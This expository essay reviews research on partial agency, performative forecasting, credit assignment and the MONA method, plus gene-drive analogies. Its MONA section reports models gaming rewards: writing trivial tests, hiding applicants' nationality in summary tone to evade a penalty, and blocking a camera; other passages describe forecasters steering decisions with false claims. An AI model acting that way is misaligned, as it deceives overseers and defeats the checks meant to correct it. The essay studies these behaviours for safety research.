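A correct forecast can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a learner can always efficiently find forecasts that pass demanding tests of calibration even though they shape the outcomes. (A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.) But some of these forecasts explain none of the variation in the outcomes. If pupils did exactly as well as their teachers expected, a forecast of 50% for every pupil would be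 correct but would not help the school identify which pupils needed help.

A predictor can drift to a fixed point even if nobody trains it to. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a post responding to the debate over Predict-O-Matic, imagines operators who keep asking the same question. Each time, the predictor takes its last forecast into account, and its answer changes until it settles on one that stays the same. The post suggests asking instead what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast. The operators could check such a forecast only if they sometimes did ignore it.

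### How a predictor could come to exploit its influence

If ordinary training leaves out the influence, something else has to bring it in. Hudson identifies four routes.

- The predictor may search over possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, either by design or because training produced an inner optimizer.
- Some selection pressure other than gradient descent may act on it, such as the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues tested, or competition between firms.
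- The predictor may learn from historical data, which it can't affect, and then generalize badly when its forecasts begin to affect events.
- Developers may build powerful predictors by some method other than gradient-based training.

Switching from one gradient-based training algorithm to another can change which forecasts are favoured, even if the data and scoring rule stay the same. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method that tries out different outputs and strengthens those followed by high scores, would credit a forecast for its effect on the event. In the worked example, this method would favour 0 or 1 over 0.5.

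If a predictor's goal is a high score, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to use its influence and to seek more. Suppose the slope in the worked example rises from 0.6 to 0.8, perhaps because more people trust the forecaster, and the honest forecast is still 0.5. Announcing 0 or 1 now scores −0.10 instead of −0.20, while announcing 0.5 still scores −0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open how much computing power a predictor would spend on increasing its influence. A network that only learned to match outcomes, like the plain predictor in the bus example, has no such reason to use or seek influence.

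### Remedies that change the score

One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts. The intensive care unit could ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. The correct answers, 20% and 90%, don't depend on the forecast as long as it affects the patient only through the decision about care. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, proved that a correct forecast always exists if the forecast is connected to the outcome only through the condition, which here is the decision about care.

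But a forecaster can still influence which condition comes about. The uncertainty penalty is 0.16 with extra care and 0.09 without it. A forecaster can persuade the unit to withhold extra care by claiming that it would raise the risk to 95%. The forecaster then correctly predicts a 90% risk without it and gets the better score. Nobody observes what the extra care would have done, so the false claim is never scored. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

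Hudson's solution uses two or more forecasters and gives each its own score minus the average score of the others. If two forecasters both tell the lie about extra care, their scores are equal and each gets zero. If one switches to the truth, and the unit acts on the more favourable forecast for each action, the patients get the care. The honest forecaster's squared error is then lower than the liar's by (0.95 − 0.20)², so it gains about 0.56 and the liar loses as much. Steering the unit toward a more predictable action no longer benefits a forecaster, because it raises both scores equally.

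The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities and that their reports are in equilibrium, so none could do better by changing its own. The list of actions must also be detailed enough, because if a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster can still influence the choice of dish. In the basic version, honesty is strictly the best policy only for the action taken. Hudson also proved that any symmetric rule that solves the problem must have this zero-sum form, and concluded that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

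Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One rewards the forecaster according to the decision maker's utility, which the decision maker must specify. The other scores the forecast on an unbiased estimate of its distance from the probability it produces. For example, suppose two similar banks receive the same forecast p, and their outcomes y₁ and y₂ (1 for a run, 0 for none) are independent once customers have heard it. The average value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − f(p))², with no penalty for uncertainty. In the worked example, the average penalty would be 0.04 for announcing 0 and zero for announcing 0.5. A full agent that valued this score would take account of its influence and still forecast honestly. But it would be indifferent between fixed points, so it might still choose the one at which the bank fails.

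*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already presented a simple class of scoring rules for yes-or-no events that discourages manipulation in a model with audits.

### Tests on trained models

Most of this work is mathematical, partly because suitable data are scarce. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) notes that no dataset currently provides a real performative shift, so its experiments simulate one. In a test with a neural network, data points that the previous model had classified negatively could copy features from other data points, which sharply reduced the network's accuracy. Regularization, which penalizes large parameters, made the drop smaller, and the best amount of regularization increased with the strength of the reaction. The test measured how reactions affect accuracy and didn't examine whether a network learns to cause them.

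*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem in measuring accuracy. In the worst case, people in the training sample react in a way that fulfils the predictions, while the wider population reacts in a way that makes them wrong. An app could therefore look accurate on its existing users and be wrong about everyone else. The paper proves limits on the resulting error and illustrates them with real data on job training that officials assigned with the help of predictions.

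Hudson tested manipulation more directly, in a simulation with eight possible actions and outcomes. A simulated decision maker read a network's forecasts and favoured the actions that seemed best. Hudson removed the stop-gradient so that training also rewarded the network for its effect on the decision. The network became more accurate about the actions that the decision maker took but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising early. With the zero-sum score, accuracy and utility kept rising. Because the experiment built the incentive to manipulate into the gradient, it provides evidence about the remedy but little about how often ordinary training would lead to manipulation.

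Hudson then took networks that had already learned to manipulate and tried to train the behaviour out of them. Scoring a network against an identical copy of itself worked about as well as restoring the stop-gradient, as expected, since the two methods produce nearly the same gradients. Scoring it against a slightly different version of itself reduced the manipulation faster and further than restoring the stop-gradient did. Hudson tentatively suggests that when the two versions disagree, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the action in dispute, which lets training escape a bad forecast where it would otherwise get stuck.

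## A reinforcement learner that must work out which actions earned the reward

Once an event has happened, a forecaster can see which forecast would have been right. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to earn more of them, without being told which actions earned which rewards. Demski discusses this problem, called credit assignment, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a later essay on partial agency. In his example, the critical action comes at step 12 and the reward doesn't arrive until step 32.

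A robot that runs a greenhouse might plant a tomato seed at step 12, which costs 1 coin, and earn 10 coins from the tomatoes at step 32. In between, it takes 19 other actions, such as sweeping the floor, that have no effect on the harvest. If it credits whatever it did just before the money arrived, it may learn to sweep the floor.

Researchers met this problem long before modern neural networks. In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules that pay each other. In one early scheme, a rule that produced a good result received money and passed some of it back to the rule that had activated it, which did the same. But a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules without contributing anything itself, much as the free-rider in the Bayesian learner benefits from the manipulator. Other researchers scored whole sets of rules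 instead of paying individual ones.

The greenhouse robot gets only one run, so it can't compare whole strategies from the same starting point. It needs another way to connect step 12 with step 32.

### Connecting an action with a later reward

One way is to divide experience into episodes and reset the greenhouse after each one. In a 40-step episode, the robot earns 9 coins if it plants the seed and 0 if it doesn't. The learner can favour the strategy that earns more without knowing which action mattered. But a 30-step episode ends before the harvest, so planting scores −1 and the robot learns not to plant, however long it trains.

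Resetting a simulation keeps its episodes independent, but an animal can't divide its life into independent episodes. *The Credit Assignment Problem* discusses a method by Glasmachers and Schmidhuber that tries every possible strategy for longer and longer stretches, with no resets. The method relies on the world returning to the same states repeatedly, so that earlier mistakes eventually stop mattering. If a robot permanently poisoned the soil while testing one strategy, every strategy it tested afterwards would look bad.

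Another of Schmidhuber's methods drops that assumption too. The strategy itself determines when to evaluate recent changes, and the program undoes them if the average reward since those changes is lower than the average over its whole lifetime. Demski points out that this method fails if someone subtracts the step number from every reward. The best actions stay the same, but rewards keep falling, so every change looks like a mistake.

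Discounting multiplies each later reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, so at step 12 the harvest counts as 10γ²⁰ coins. If γ is 0.95, that is about 3.6 coins and planting is worthwhile. If γ is 0.85, it is about 0.4 coins, less than the seed costs, so even a robot that learned perfectly would not plant. On a single run, the sweeping at step 31 gets more credit for the harvest than the planting at step 12, so discounting doesn't identify which action produced the harvest. It only limits how far ahead the learner has to look, by assuming that later effects don't matter.

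A learned value estimate does pick out step 12. In actor-critic learning, one part of the program, the critic, predicts the total reward still to come, and another part, the actor, chooses the actions. Let V be the critic's prediction before an action, V′ its prediction afterwards, and r the immediate reward. Without discounting, the action's credit is r + V′ − V. If the robot rarely plants anything, V is about 0 before step 12, and V′ is 10 once the seed is in the soil. Planting gets −1 + 10 − 0 = 9. Sweeping at step 20 gets 0 + 10 − 10 = 0. The action at step 32 gets 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, because the critic had already predicted the money.

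The critic has to learn these predictions first. In the simplest version, it replaces each prediction with r + V′ after every step. The first harvest changes only the prediction for step 32, the next harvest changes the one for step 31, and the prediction for the moment just after planting doesn't change until the 20th harvest. So the robot has to pass through the same situations many times and recognize them. If it can't tell whether there is a seed in the soil, V′ equals V and planting gets a credit of −1.

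Policy gradients can work without a critic. They credit each action with all the reward that comes after it and make the action more likely in proportion to that reward. Suppose the robot plants in half of its runs and, independently, sweeps at step 20 in half of them. The average reward from step 12 onward is 9 if it plants and 0 if it doesn't. From step 20 onward, the average is 5 whether or not the robot sweeps, so over many runs the updates toward and away from sweeping cancel out. Demski compares this to giving a chief executive a share of each quarter's earnings without knowing whether the executive deserves it. The incentive is right on average but very noisy. He thought policy gradients also depend on the learner repeatedly returning to the same situation, but he was unsure and asked specialists to correct him.

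A learner that relies on these methods will also miss channels of influence whose effects its critic can't foresee or that happen only once.

### The gradient gap

Even a robot that knew exactly which action had earned each coin wouldn't know what other actions would have earned, whereas a forecaster can calculate how other forecasts would have scored. If a forecaster announces 30% and the event happens, its squared error is 0.49, and it can work out that 40% would have given 0.36, so it knows to adjust upward. The robot knows that planting tomatoes earned 9 coins, but it doesn't know what cucumbers would have earned, so it can't tell whether 9 is good or bad.

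Demski calls this difference the gradient gap. A learner needs a direction in which a change is more likely than not to be an improvement. Prediction supplies this direction automatically, because an answer closer to what happened is better by definition. A learner that acts must get its direction from another source, which in actor-critic learning is the critic, a predictor. Policy gradients narrow the gap but are noisier and need more repetition. Evolution avoids the gap because reproductive success itself provides the direction, but an individual animal can't learn this way within its lifetime. Demski labelled this part of the essay intuitive and conjectural.

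He considered the gap a weakness in the theory of learning. AIXI, an idealized agent, learns to predict by Solomonoff induction and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Theorists have good mathematical guarantees for its predictions, but they can say little more about its actions than that they are best according to AIXI's own beliefs, which is true of any agent that chooses this way. The problem is also circular, because a learner needs good predictions to judge which of its ways of thinking are useful, but much of the useful thinking goes into making those predictions.

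### A short-sighted part inside a far-sighted agent

If the robot's actions depend on its critic, the critic's predictions have to be accurate. Suppose a fault raises the critic's prediction from 0 to 50 coins whenever the robot sweeps the floor. Sweeping then gets a credit of 50, and the robot sweeps all day. Training the critic for accuracy would correct the prediction as soon as the coins failed to arrive. But if the robot adjusted the predictions to increase the credit its actions received, it would keep the fault and look for more like it.

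Demski inferred that such a learner needs two levels. A protected level forms beliefs and is judged only on their accuracy, and a second level uses those beliefs to learn what to do. He found this arrangement both unsatisfying and impractical. The robot has good reason to spend more effort predicting the price of tomatoes than predicting where dust will settle. But if usefulness can influence what the protected level believes, and not just which questions it works on, the beliefs can be corrupted.

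The arrangement is odd for a supposedly full agent, which would try to maximize utility when it looked at the world and accuracy when it looked at its beliefs. Demski remarked that "that's two different consequentialist agents!" If the agent freed itself from the protected level to pursue its goal, it would lose what had made it able to pursue that goal. Demski saw no contradiction in the design for a partial agent.

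His later post *Myopia Mythology* claims that, in general, far-sighted agents rely on short-sighted world models, which try to answer each question as well as they can in isolation. Demski described the post as "more crazy" than his earlier ones. A reader asked for a more rigorous argument and objected that people sometimes prefer officials who can make exceptions over those who only follow rules. The same reader observed that short-sighted systems can also rely on far-sighted agents. Scientists want money, power and status, but the incentives of science are meant to turn their efforts into accurate results.

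Demski's argument gives good reason for a learner to keep some part that is judged on its accuracy, but it doesn't show that the whole agent must be short-sighted. With an accurate critic, the greenhouse robot could plant an olive tree that bears fruit 500 steps later. It would also have an instrumental reason to protect the critic, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal.

### The conjecture that learning never reaches full agency

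Shortly before writing *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski conjectured that no learning system can reach full agency in the sense of eventually learning to take every Pareto improvement. Here, a Pareto improvement is a change that increases the reward counted at some of the learner's decision points and decreases it at none.

For example, a robot decides each morning whether to prune its plants. Pruning costs 1 coin that day and brings in 1.5 coins the next day, and each morning the robot counts all later coins at half their value. Pruning today is therefore worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25, so the robot never prunes. Yet today it values pruning on a later morning at −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25.

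If the robot pruned every morning for a week, the first morning's choice would lose 0.25 on its own pruning and gain 0.25 on each of the other six. Every later morning would also gain 1.5 coins from the previous day's pruning. The total would be higher at all seven decision points than if the robot never pruned, but a learner that trains each morning's choice on that morning's weights alone will not learn to prune every morning.

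Demski's own reason for doubting the conjecture was instrumental convergence. The robot is dynamically inconsistent because its later choices are not the ones it would have wanted earlier. This morning it gains 0.25 for every later morning on which it can commit itself to pruning, so it has a reason to make that commitment if it can rewrite its own program. Demski expected many systems to modify themselves toward consistency in this way. If any system that comes near full agency is drawn the rest of the way, incentives that push a learner close enough shouldn't be very hard to find.

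In the pruning example, however, the attraction has a limit. The robot would still skip today's pruning and commit to all the rest. Its later choices would then match this morning's weights, but it would have no reason to start counting tomorrow's coins at full value.

*The Credit Assignment Problem* offers an argument for the conjecture. If learning to act always requires predictions, either learned or built in, and predictive models always introduce some form of short-sightedness, then no learning system would produce full agency. The second premise is weaker. Demski supported it mainly with a decision problem in which someone else predicts the agent's choice, and he wrote that he was not highly confident in the whole view. The conjecture is also vague, because he had not defined what it means to learn to take every Pareto improvement.

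### What competence at long-range goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a result close to the other half of the argument, that learning to act requires predictions. The paper considers agents that choose actions to achieve a given goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

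The theorem states that anyone who knows how such an agent acts can work out the probabilities that govern its environment. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state. The estimate recovered from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and the agent is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and about 0.01 at depth 5,001. An agent needs a more accurate model for longer goals, even if it often fails.

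The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. For example, to find the chance that a seed sprouts, one could ask the robot to plant 20 seeds and achieve either "more than k sprout" or "at most k sprout". Its first action commits it to one of the two. If it switches from the first goal to the second when k is about 14, the chance is about 70%. This number can be inferred from the robot's choices even if the robot never stated it or stored it separately.

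Richens and colleagues also proved that short-sighted agents need no such model. If every goal has to be achieved at the next step, even an optimal agent's choices may put no limits on the probabilities. For example, a robot's preference for one action over another shows which is more likely to work, but each action's chance of success could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't rule out that a particular short-sighted agent has learned a world model anyway.

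They tested the recovery method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's conditions. The average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem supports Demski's view that far-sighted action depends on prediction, and it doesn't assume any particular training method. It doesn't support his two-level design, because the model may be spread throughout the agent's behaviour and the proof doesn't require a protected part that is judged on its accuracy. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the environment completely and get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a greenhouse with poisoned soil. The conjecture remains open because a world model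 is necessary for long-range competence but may not be enough for full agency.

### Short-sightedness by design

If learning often produces partial agents anyway, engineers might deliberately choose which channels to leave out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The paper's senior author, Rohin Shah, had argued with Demski about partial agency in 2019.

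Their target is reward hacking that takes several steps, where at least two of the steps are needed and neither is enough alone. In state sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all later steps j and E stands for the expected value. Myopic training keeps only r(sᵢ, aᵢ), which is the same as setting γ to zero. Such an agent would never plant the tomato seed, because planting costs a coin now.

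MONA adds foresight through a second reward. An overseer judges how useful each action looks for the future and gives it an approval reward rA. The agent then maximizes rI(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rA(sᵢ, aᵢ), where rI is the immediate reward. An overseer who knows about tomatoes might give planting an approval of 9, which outweighs the cost of the seed. But the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

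This restriction makes the overseer different from an ordinary critic. Suppose the robot could loosen the greenhouse's scales at step 12, so that the tomatoes seem heavier and sell for 30 coins at step 32. A critic would learn to expect the extra money and credit the tampering. An overseer who sees no use in loosening the scales would not approve it, even without suspecting fraud.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in a causal diagram of the training objective, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its immediate state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It can still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer. They also showed that MONA finds an optimal strategy if approval equals the future reward an optimal agent would earn. If approval is instead based on the results expected from a merely competent expert, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert.

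### Tests of MONA

The main experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. The only difference was whether rewards from later steps could change how the agent acted at earlier ones.

In the programming task, a language model (Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, but not for covering the problem well. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem that required a sorted list, it repeated one test ten times with a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

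The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They acknowledged that this probably affected the training in subtle ways.

In the loan task, the same model summarized an application and then decided from its own summary whether to accept. In the invented data, the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A second model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

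Ordinary training produced an agent that scored nearly perfectly with almost no penalties. It encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The experimenters ran each method five times. The result did not depend on the penalty, since the ordinary agent encoded nationality in the same way when the experimenters accidentally reversed the penalty's sign.

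The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a grid, usually four squares by four. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects this. The agent can block the camera with one box, then get both boxes into the hole and collect 2 points instead of 1, minus 0.01 for each step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined the released data from runs with a neural network. In that data, the ordinary agent finished with a hacking rate of 91.5% and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. MONA also trained the hack out of an agent that had started out always using it.

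A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried taking turns, sometimes hinting at their limits in messages or encoding them in their bids, but they always returned to bidding up to their limits. MONA produced the same behaviour, so there was no reward hacking for it to prevent.

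### The horizon and the source of approval

Engineers can also choose a horizon between a single step and the whole episode. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task and more likely to block the camera. When the experimenters added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

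An agent that looks further ahead, and so takes account of more of its influence, can still do worse by its own measure if it leaves some of that influence out. In one small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

The source of the approval matters at least as much as the horizon. In a variation on the loan task, a fixed copy of the model read each summary, and the approval was based on the copy's decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to encode nationality in a way that influenced the copy, and the hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safest end, an overseer approves only actions that would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. At the other end, the overseer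 plays out the whole task and rewards the agent for the observed result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Delegating the forecast to a prediction market lies in between, since traders might notice that an encoded summary predicts a high reward even if no one explains why.

MONA's main drawback is that it rules out good plans the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder and later turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In the loan task, MONA reduced the measured reward by more than half the maximum, although the lost reward came from using information the agent was supposed to ignore. For these reasons, the paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't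 prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that listed the expected answers, and a penalty for long code removed the advantage of doing so.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath replaced it with classifiers that learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, mostly with one run per setting, and that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The pilot therefore gives almost no evidence that learned approval is safe, and the agent's low success rate may only reflect the short training.

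### The dispute over myopic training

Some readers doubted that approval could train a useful agent. When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah summarized the *MONA* paper in a post, one reader asked in the discussion whether a computer-using agent would learn actions that impressed its judges without getting anything done. The reply was that judges of a fairly weak agent would make occasional mistakes and then approve the steps that corrected them, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The reply also included a recommendation to let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, but not its later results.

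A deeper objection comes largely from *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Myopic training removes the reward for long plans, but the agent may still have its own reasons to make them. As Farquhar and colleagues present the concern, an agent might think about its goals and its own construction, then choose a single action that commits its future selves to serving those goals. The goals need not match the reward it trained on. An agent that does well in training for unrelated reasons might also be the sort that considers this a good idea.

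Farquhar and colleagues called the concern reasonable but replied that training gives the agent no incentive to act this way and that they did not think it would necessarily happen. They added that reinforcement learning gives designers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves than anyone has over how a human does. Another reader compared the setup to economic models in which each generation maximizes its own welfare and may want to restrict what the next can do. The answer was that such conflicts could arise if the overseer was bad enough.

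The reply addresses what training rewards, but Ngo's objection is about what the trained agent wants. Hubinger similarly points out that an agent with far-reaching goals can behave myopically throughout training. The experiments provide little evidence on Ngo's objection, because the language-model tasks had only two steps and the agents in Camera Dropbox were tables of values or small neural networks, which could not reason about their future selves. Instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to constrain its later choices only if it has acquired a goal that extends beyond the present step.

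## Genes and firms under selection

Demski's main evidence that partial agency is common in nature was evolution. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, he pointed out that natural selection favors genes that reproduce faster than their rivals, so a gene can succeed by slowing its rivals as well as by helping its carriers. He thought this usually does little damage, because a gene has few ways to harm organisms that don't carry it, and other genes tend to evolve countermeasures. But he concluded that we can't quite describe evolution as optimizing something.

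### Success relative to rivals

Demski later imagined a gene whose carriers pollute the air for everyone but suffer slightly less from it than non-carriers. Let p be the share of the population that carries the gene, and suppose that each offspring has one parent. Non-carriers leave w₀ = 1.2 − 0.6p offspring on average, and carriers leave w₁ = 1.2 − 0.5p. Carriers always leave more offspring, so the gene spreads until everyone has it. The population grew by 20% a generation before the gene appeared, and it shrinks by 30% a generation once everyone carries it.

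The average number of offspring is w̄ = pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀. As the gene spreads, it changes at the rate

dw̄/dp = (w₁ − w₀) + p(dw₁/dp) + (1 − p)(dw₀/dp).

Selection depends only on the first term, which compares carriers with non-carriers in the current population. When half the population carries the gene, this term is +0.05. The other two terms, which measure how the gene's spread affects everyone, add up to −0.55. Selection works as if the make-up of the population were fixed, much as the stallholder treated his rival's crates as fixed each morning.

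### A chromosome that eliminates females

Some real genes do similar damage by changing the sex ratio. Males and females are usually about equally common, and the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why. If males are rare, a newborn male can expect more offspring than a newborn female. Parents with a genetic tendency to have sons therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The same reasoning applies when females are rare.

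In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios*, Hamilton (1967) showed that this argument fails for genes on the Y chromosome. In mammals and many insects, a father passes his Y chromosome only to his sons, so his daughters do nothing to spread a gene on it.

Hamilton imagined a mutation on the Y chromosome that makes sperm carrying it always reach the egg first. A male with the mutation has only sons, and they all inherit it. Mating is random, each female has two offspring, and one male in 1,000 has the mutation at the start. A female who mates with a normal male has one daughter and one normal son on average, while a female who mates with a mutant male has two mutant sons. The ratio of mutant to normal males therefore doubles every generation. With 1,000 females at the start, these assumptions give the following averages.

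| Generation | Females | Normal males | Mutant males | Mutant share of males |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 970 | 970 | 31 | 3% |
| 8 | 783 | 783 | 201 | 20% |
| 10 | 412 | 412 | 422 | 51% |
| 12 | 67 | 67 | 273 | 80% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 23 | 94% |

For the first few generations, the mutation spreads with almost no effect on the population. By generation 10, half the males carry it and the number of females has fallen by more than half. After that, the number of mutant males also falls, because there are too few females to bear sons. But selection still favours the mutation. In generation 12 there are about five males for every female, so a normal male has 0.2 sons on average and a mutant male has 0.4. In generation 15 the expected number of females drops below one, and the mutation dies out with the population.

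Simoni, Hammond and colleagues have since produced such a collapse in the laboratory, reported in *A male-biased sex-distorter gene drive for the human malaria vector Anopheles gambiae* (2020). They engineered a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of its carriers' offspring. This one also shreds the X chromosome during sperm production, so about 93% of male carriers' offspring are male. They released it into four cages of 600 mosquitoes. In the two cages where it started at 2.5% of the gene copies, the populations died out at generations 9 and 13. In the two where it started at 25%, they died out at generations 5 and 6.

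The drive also made females with two copies sterile, which contributed to the collapse along with the skewed sex ratio. Two earlier versions failed to spread in cages because they reduced their carriers' fertility too much, and one of them disappeared after two generations. Selection quickly removed a drive that harmed its own carriers, but it did not remove the later drive, which was destroying the whole population.

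### What keeps such genes in check

Hamilton expected other chromosomes to evolve suppressors of the mutant Y. An ordinary chromosome passes through daughters as well as sons. When females are rare, a gene on one that disables the mutant Y gives its carrier more daughters, who on average leave more offspring than sons do. The suppressor spreads for the reason Fisher gave, and saving the population is a side effect. Hamilton thought it would slow the mutant Y and hide its effect, but never stop it completely.

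*Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes *Paris*, a driver on the X chromosome of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. Over about two decades, *Paris* spread from southeast Africa as far north as Egypt and left mostly females in the populations it reached. Suppressors followed within a few years and restored the normal sex ratio.

But suppressors don't explain every case. In a related fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, males with a certain driver have only daughters. Biologists have studied it since the 1930s without finding a suppressor, yet its frequency has stayed stable and reaches at most about 30%. Fisher, White and colleagues (2025), in *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency*, found that males with this driver and females with two copies died more often than other flies of the same sex. Females with one copy had the most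 offspring. This can help keep the driver at an intermediate frequency, because more females have two copies as it becomes common.

Mating habits can also hold a driver back. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* examines a driver that doesn't affect the sex ratio. A model predicts that 66% of newborn mice would carry it if each female mated with only one male, but only 11.8% of 3,126 newborns did. Many females mate with several males, and in laboratory tests male carriers fathered only about 11% of the offspring when competing with a normal male.

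Some drivers may be too weak to destroy a population. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, modelled an X-chromosome driver using Hamilton's assumptions, under which each male fathers at most four offspring, two with each of two females. A population that is less than a quarter male therefore can't replace itself, so a driver causes extinction only if more than 75% of its carriers' working sperm contain the X. Meng and Yamashita studied a driver in *Drosophila melanogaster* that averaged about 73%, and proposed that this weakness lets it avoid extinction. Within a population, however, Price and colleagues expect stronger drivers to outcompete weaker ones. Weak drivers may be common partly because populations with stronger ones have died out.

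No one knows how often that happens. Simoni and colleagues cite one local crash of wild flies, but Fisher and colleagues note that extinction in the wild is hard to verify. The cage experiments may also exaggerate the danger, because a few hundred mosquitoes have little chance of producing a resistant mutation. In *Sex distorter male drive for resistance-resilient population control*, Grilli, Vertsimakha and colleagues (2026) simulated a very large population with three kinds of drive. In every case, the number of females fell and then recovered as resistance evolved.

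All of this supports Demski's claim about the selection process. Suppressors, harm to carriers and competition between males all work through relative success, and none requires a gene to take account of its effect on the population. Instrumental convergence doesn't apply here, because a gene can't reason about what would help it.

### Hypotheses that gain by surprising the others

A Bayesian learner also selects for relative success, so a free-rider can overtake a hypothesis that makes the world easier for both to predict. In 2020, Demski described how a hypothesis could gain by making the world harder for others to predict.

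He imagined a predictor that prints diagnostic logs for people to read. Every hypothesis can write in the logs, and people pay more attention to hypotheses with more weight. Suppose hypothesis H has 10% of the weight and prints a stock tip. Readers buy the stock and the price jumps. H had given this jump a probability of 0.9, while the other hypotheses had given it 0.01, so Bayes' rule raises H's weight from 10% to about 91%.

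The learner as a whole had given the jump a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is 2.3 nats. Without the tip, and with every hypothesis giving a quiet day a probability of 0.99, its loss would have been 0.01 nats. The manipulation has made the learner's forecast much worse and given the manipulator control of later forecasts.

Once H has most of the weight, the learner predicts the events that H causes. A rival can overtake H by causing events that H doesn't predict. Demski concluded that hypotheses that make events as unpredictable as possible for the rest of the system would come to dominate the learner. He added that the logs are not essential, because predictions can influence events too.

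One reader asked how a hypothesis could "want" a better score or print messages, since in probability theory it is just an event. Demski replied that in a working system each hypothesis could be a program. He used "want" to mean only that programs which behave this way tend to gain weight. He was more cautious about neural networks, because gradient descent gradually adjusts one hypothesis rather than weighing many against each other.

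Partial agency looks less reassuring in this example than in the case of the bus forecaster. The learner does not use its influence to improve its own accuracy, but people who follow the stock tips are still manipulated.

### The exchange about evolutionary algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps the best-performing models in a population and makes varied copies of them. Ofer, a commenter on *Partial Agency*, argued that such algorithms would tend to produce far-sighted models, because a parameter value that worsens results now but improves them later should be more likely to survive to the end of training than one that does the opposite.

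Ofer later gave an example with two questions. No model can beat chance on the first, but a model with a high value of one parameter answers it in a way that makes the second question easier. Gradient descent does not reinforce the high value for this effect. Ofer expected an evolutionary algorithm to favour the high value, because models with it would do better on the second question.

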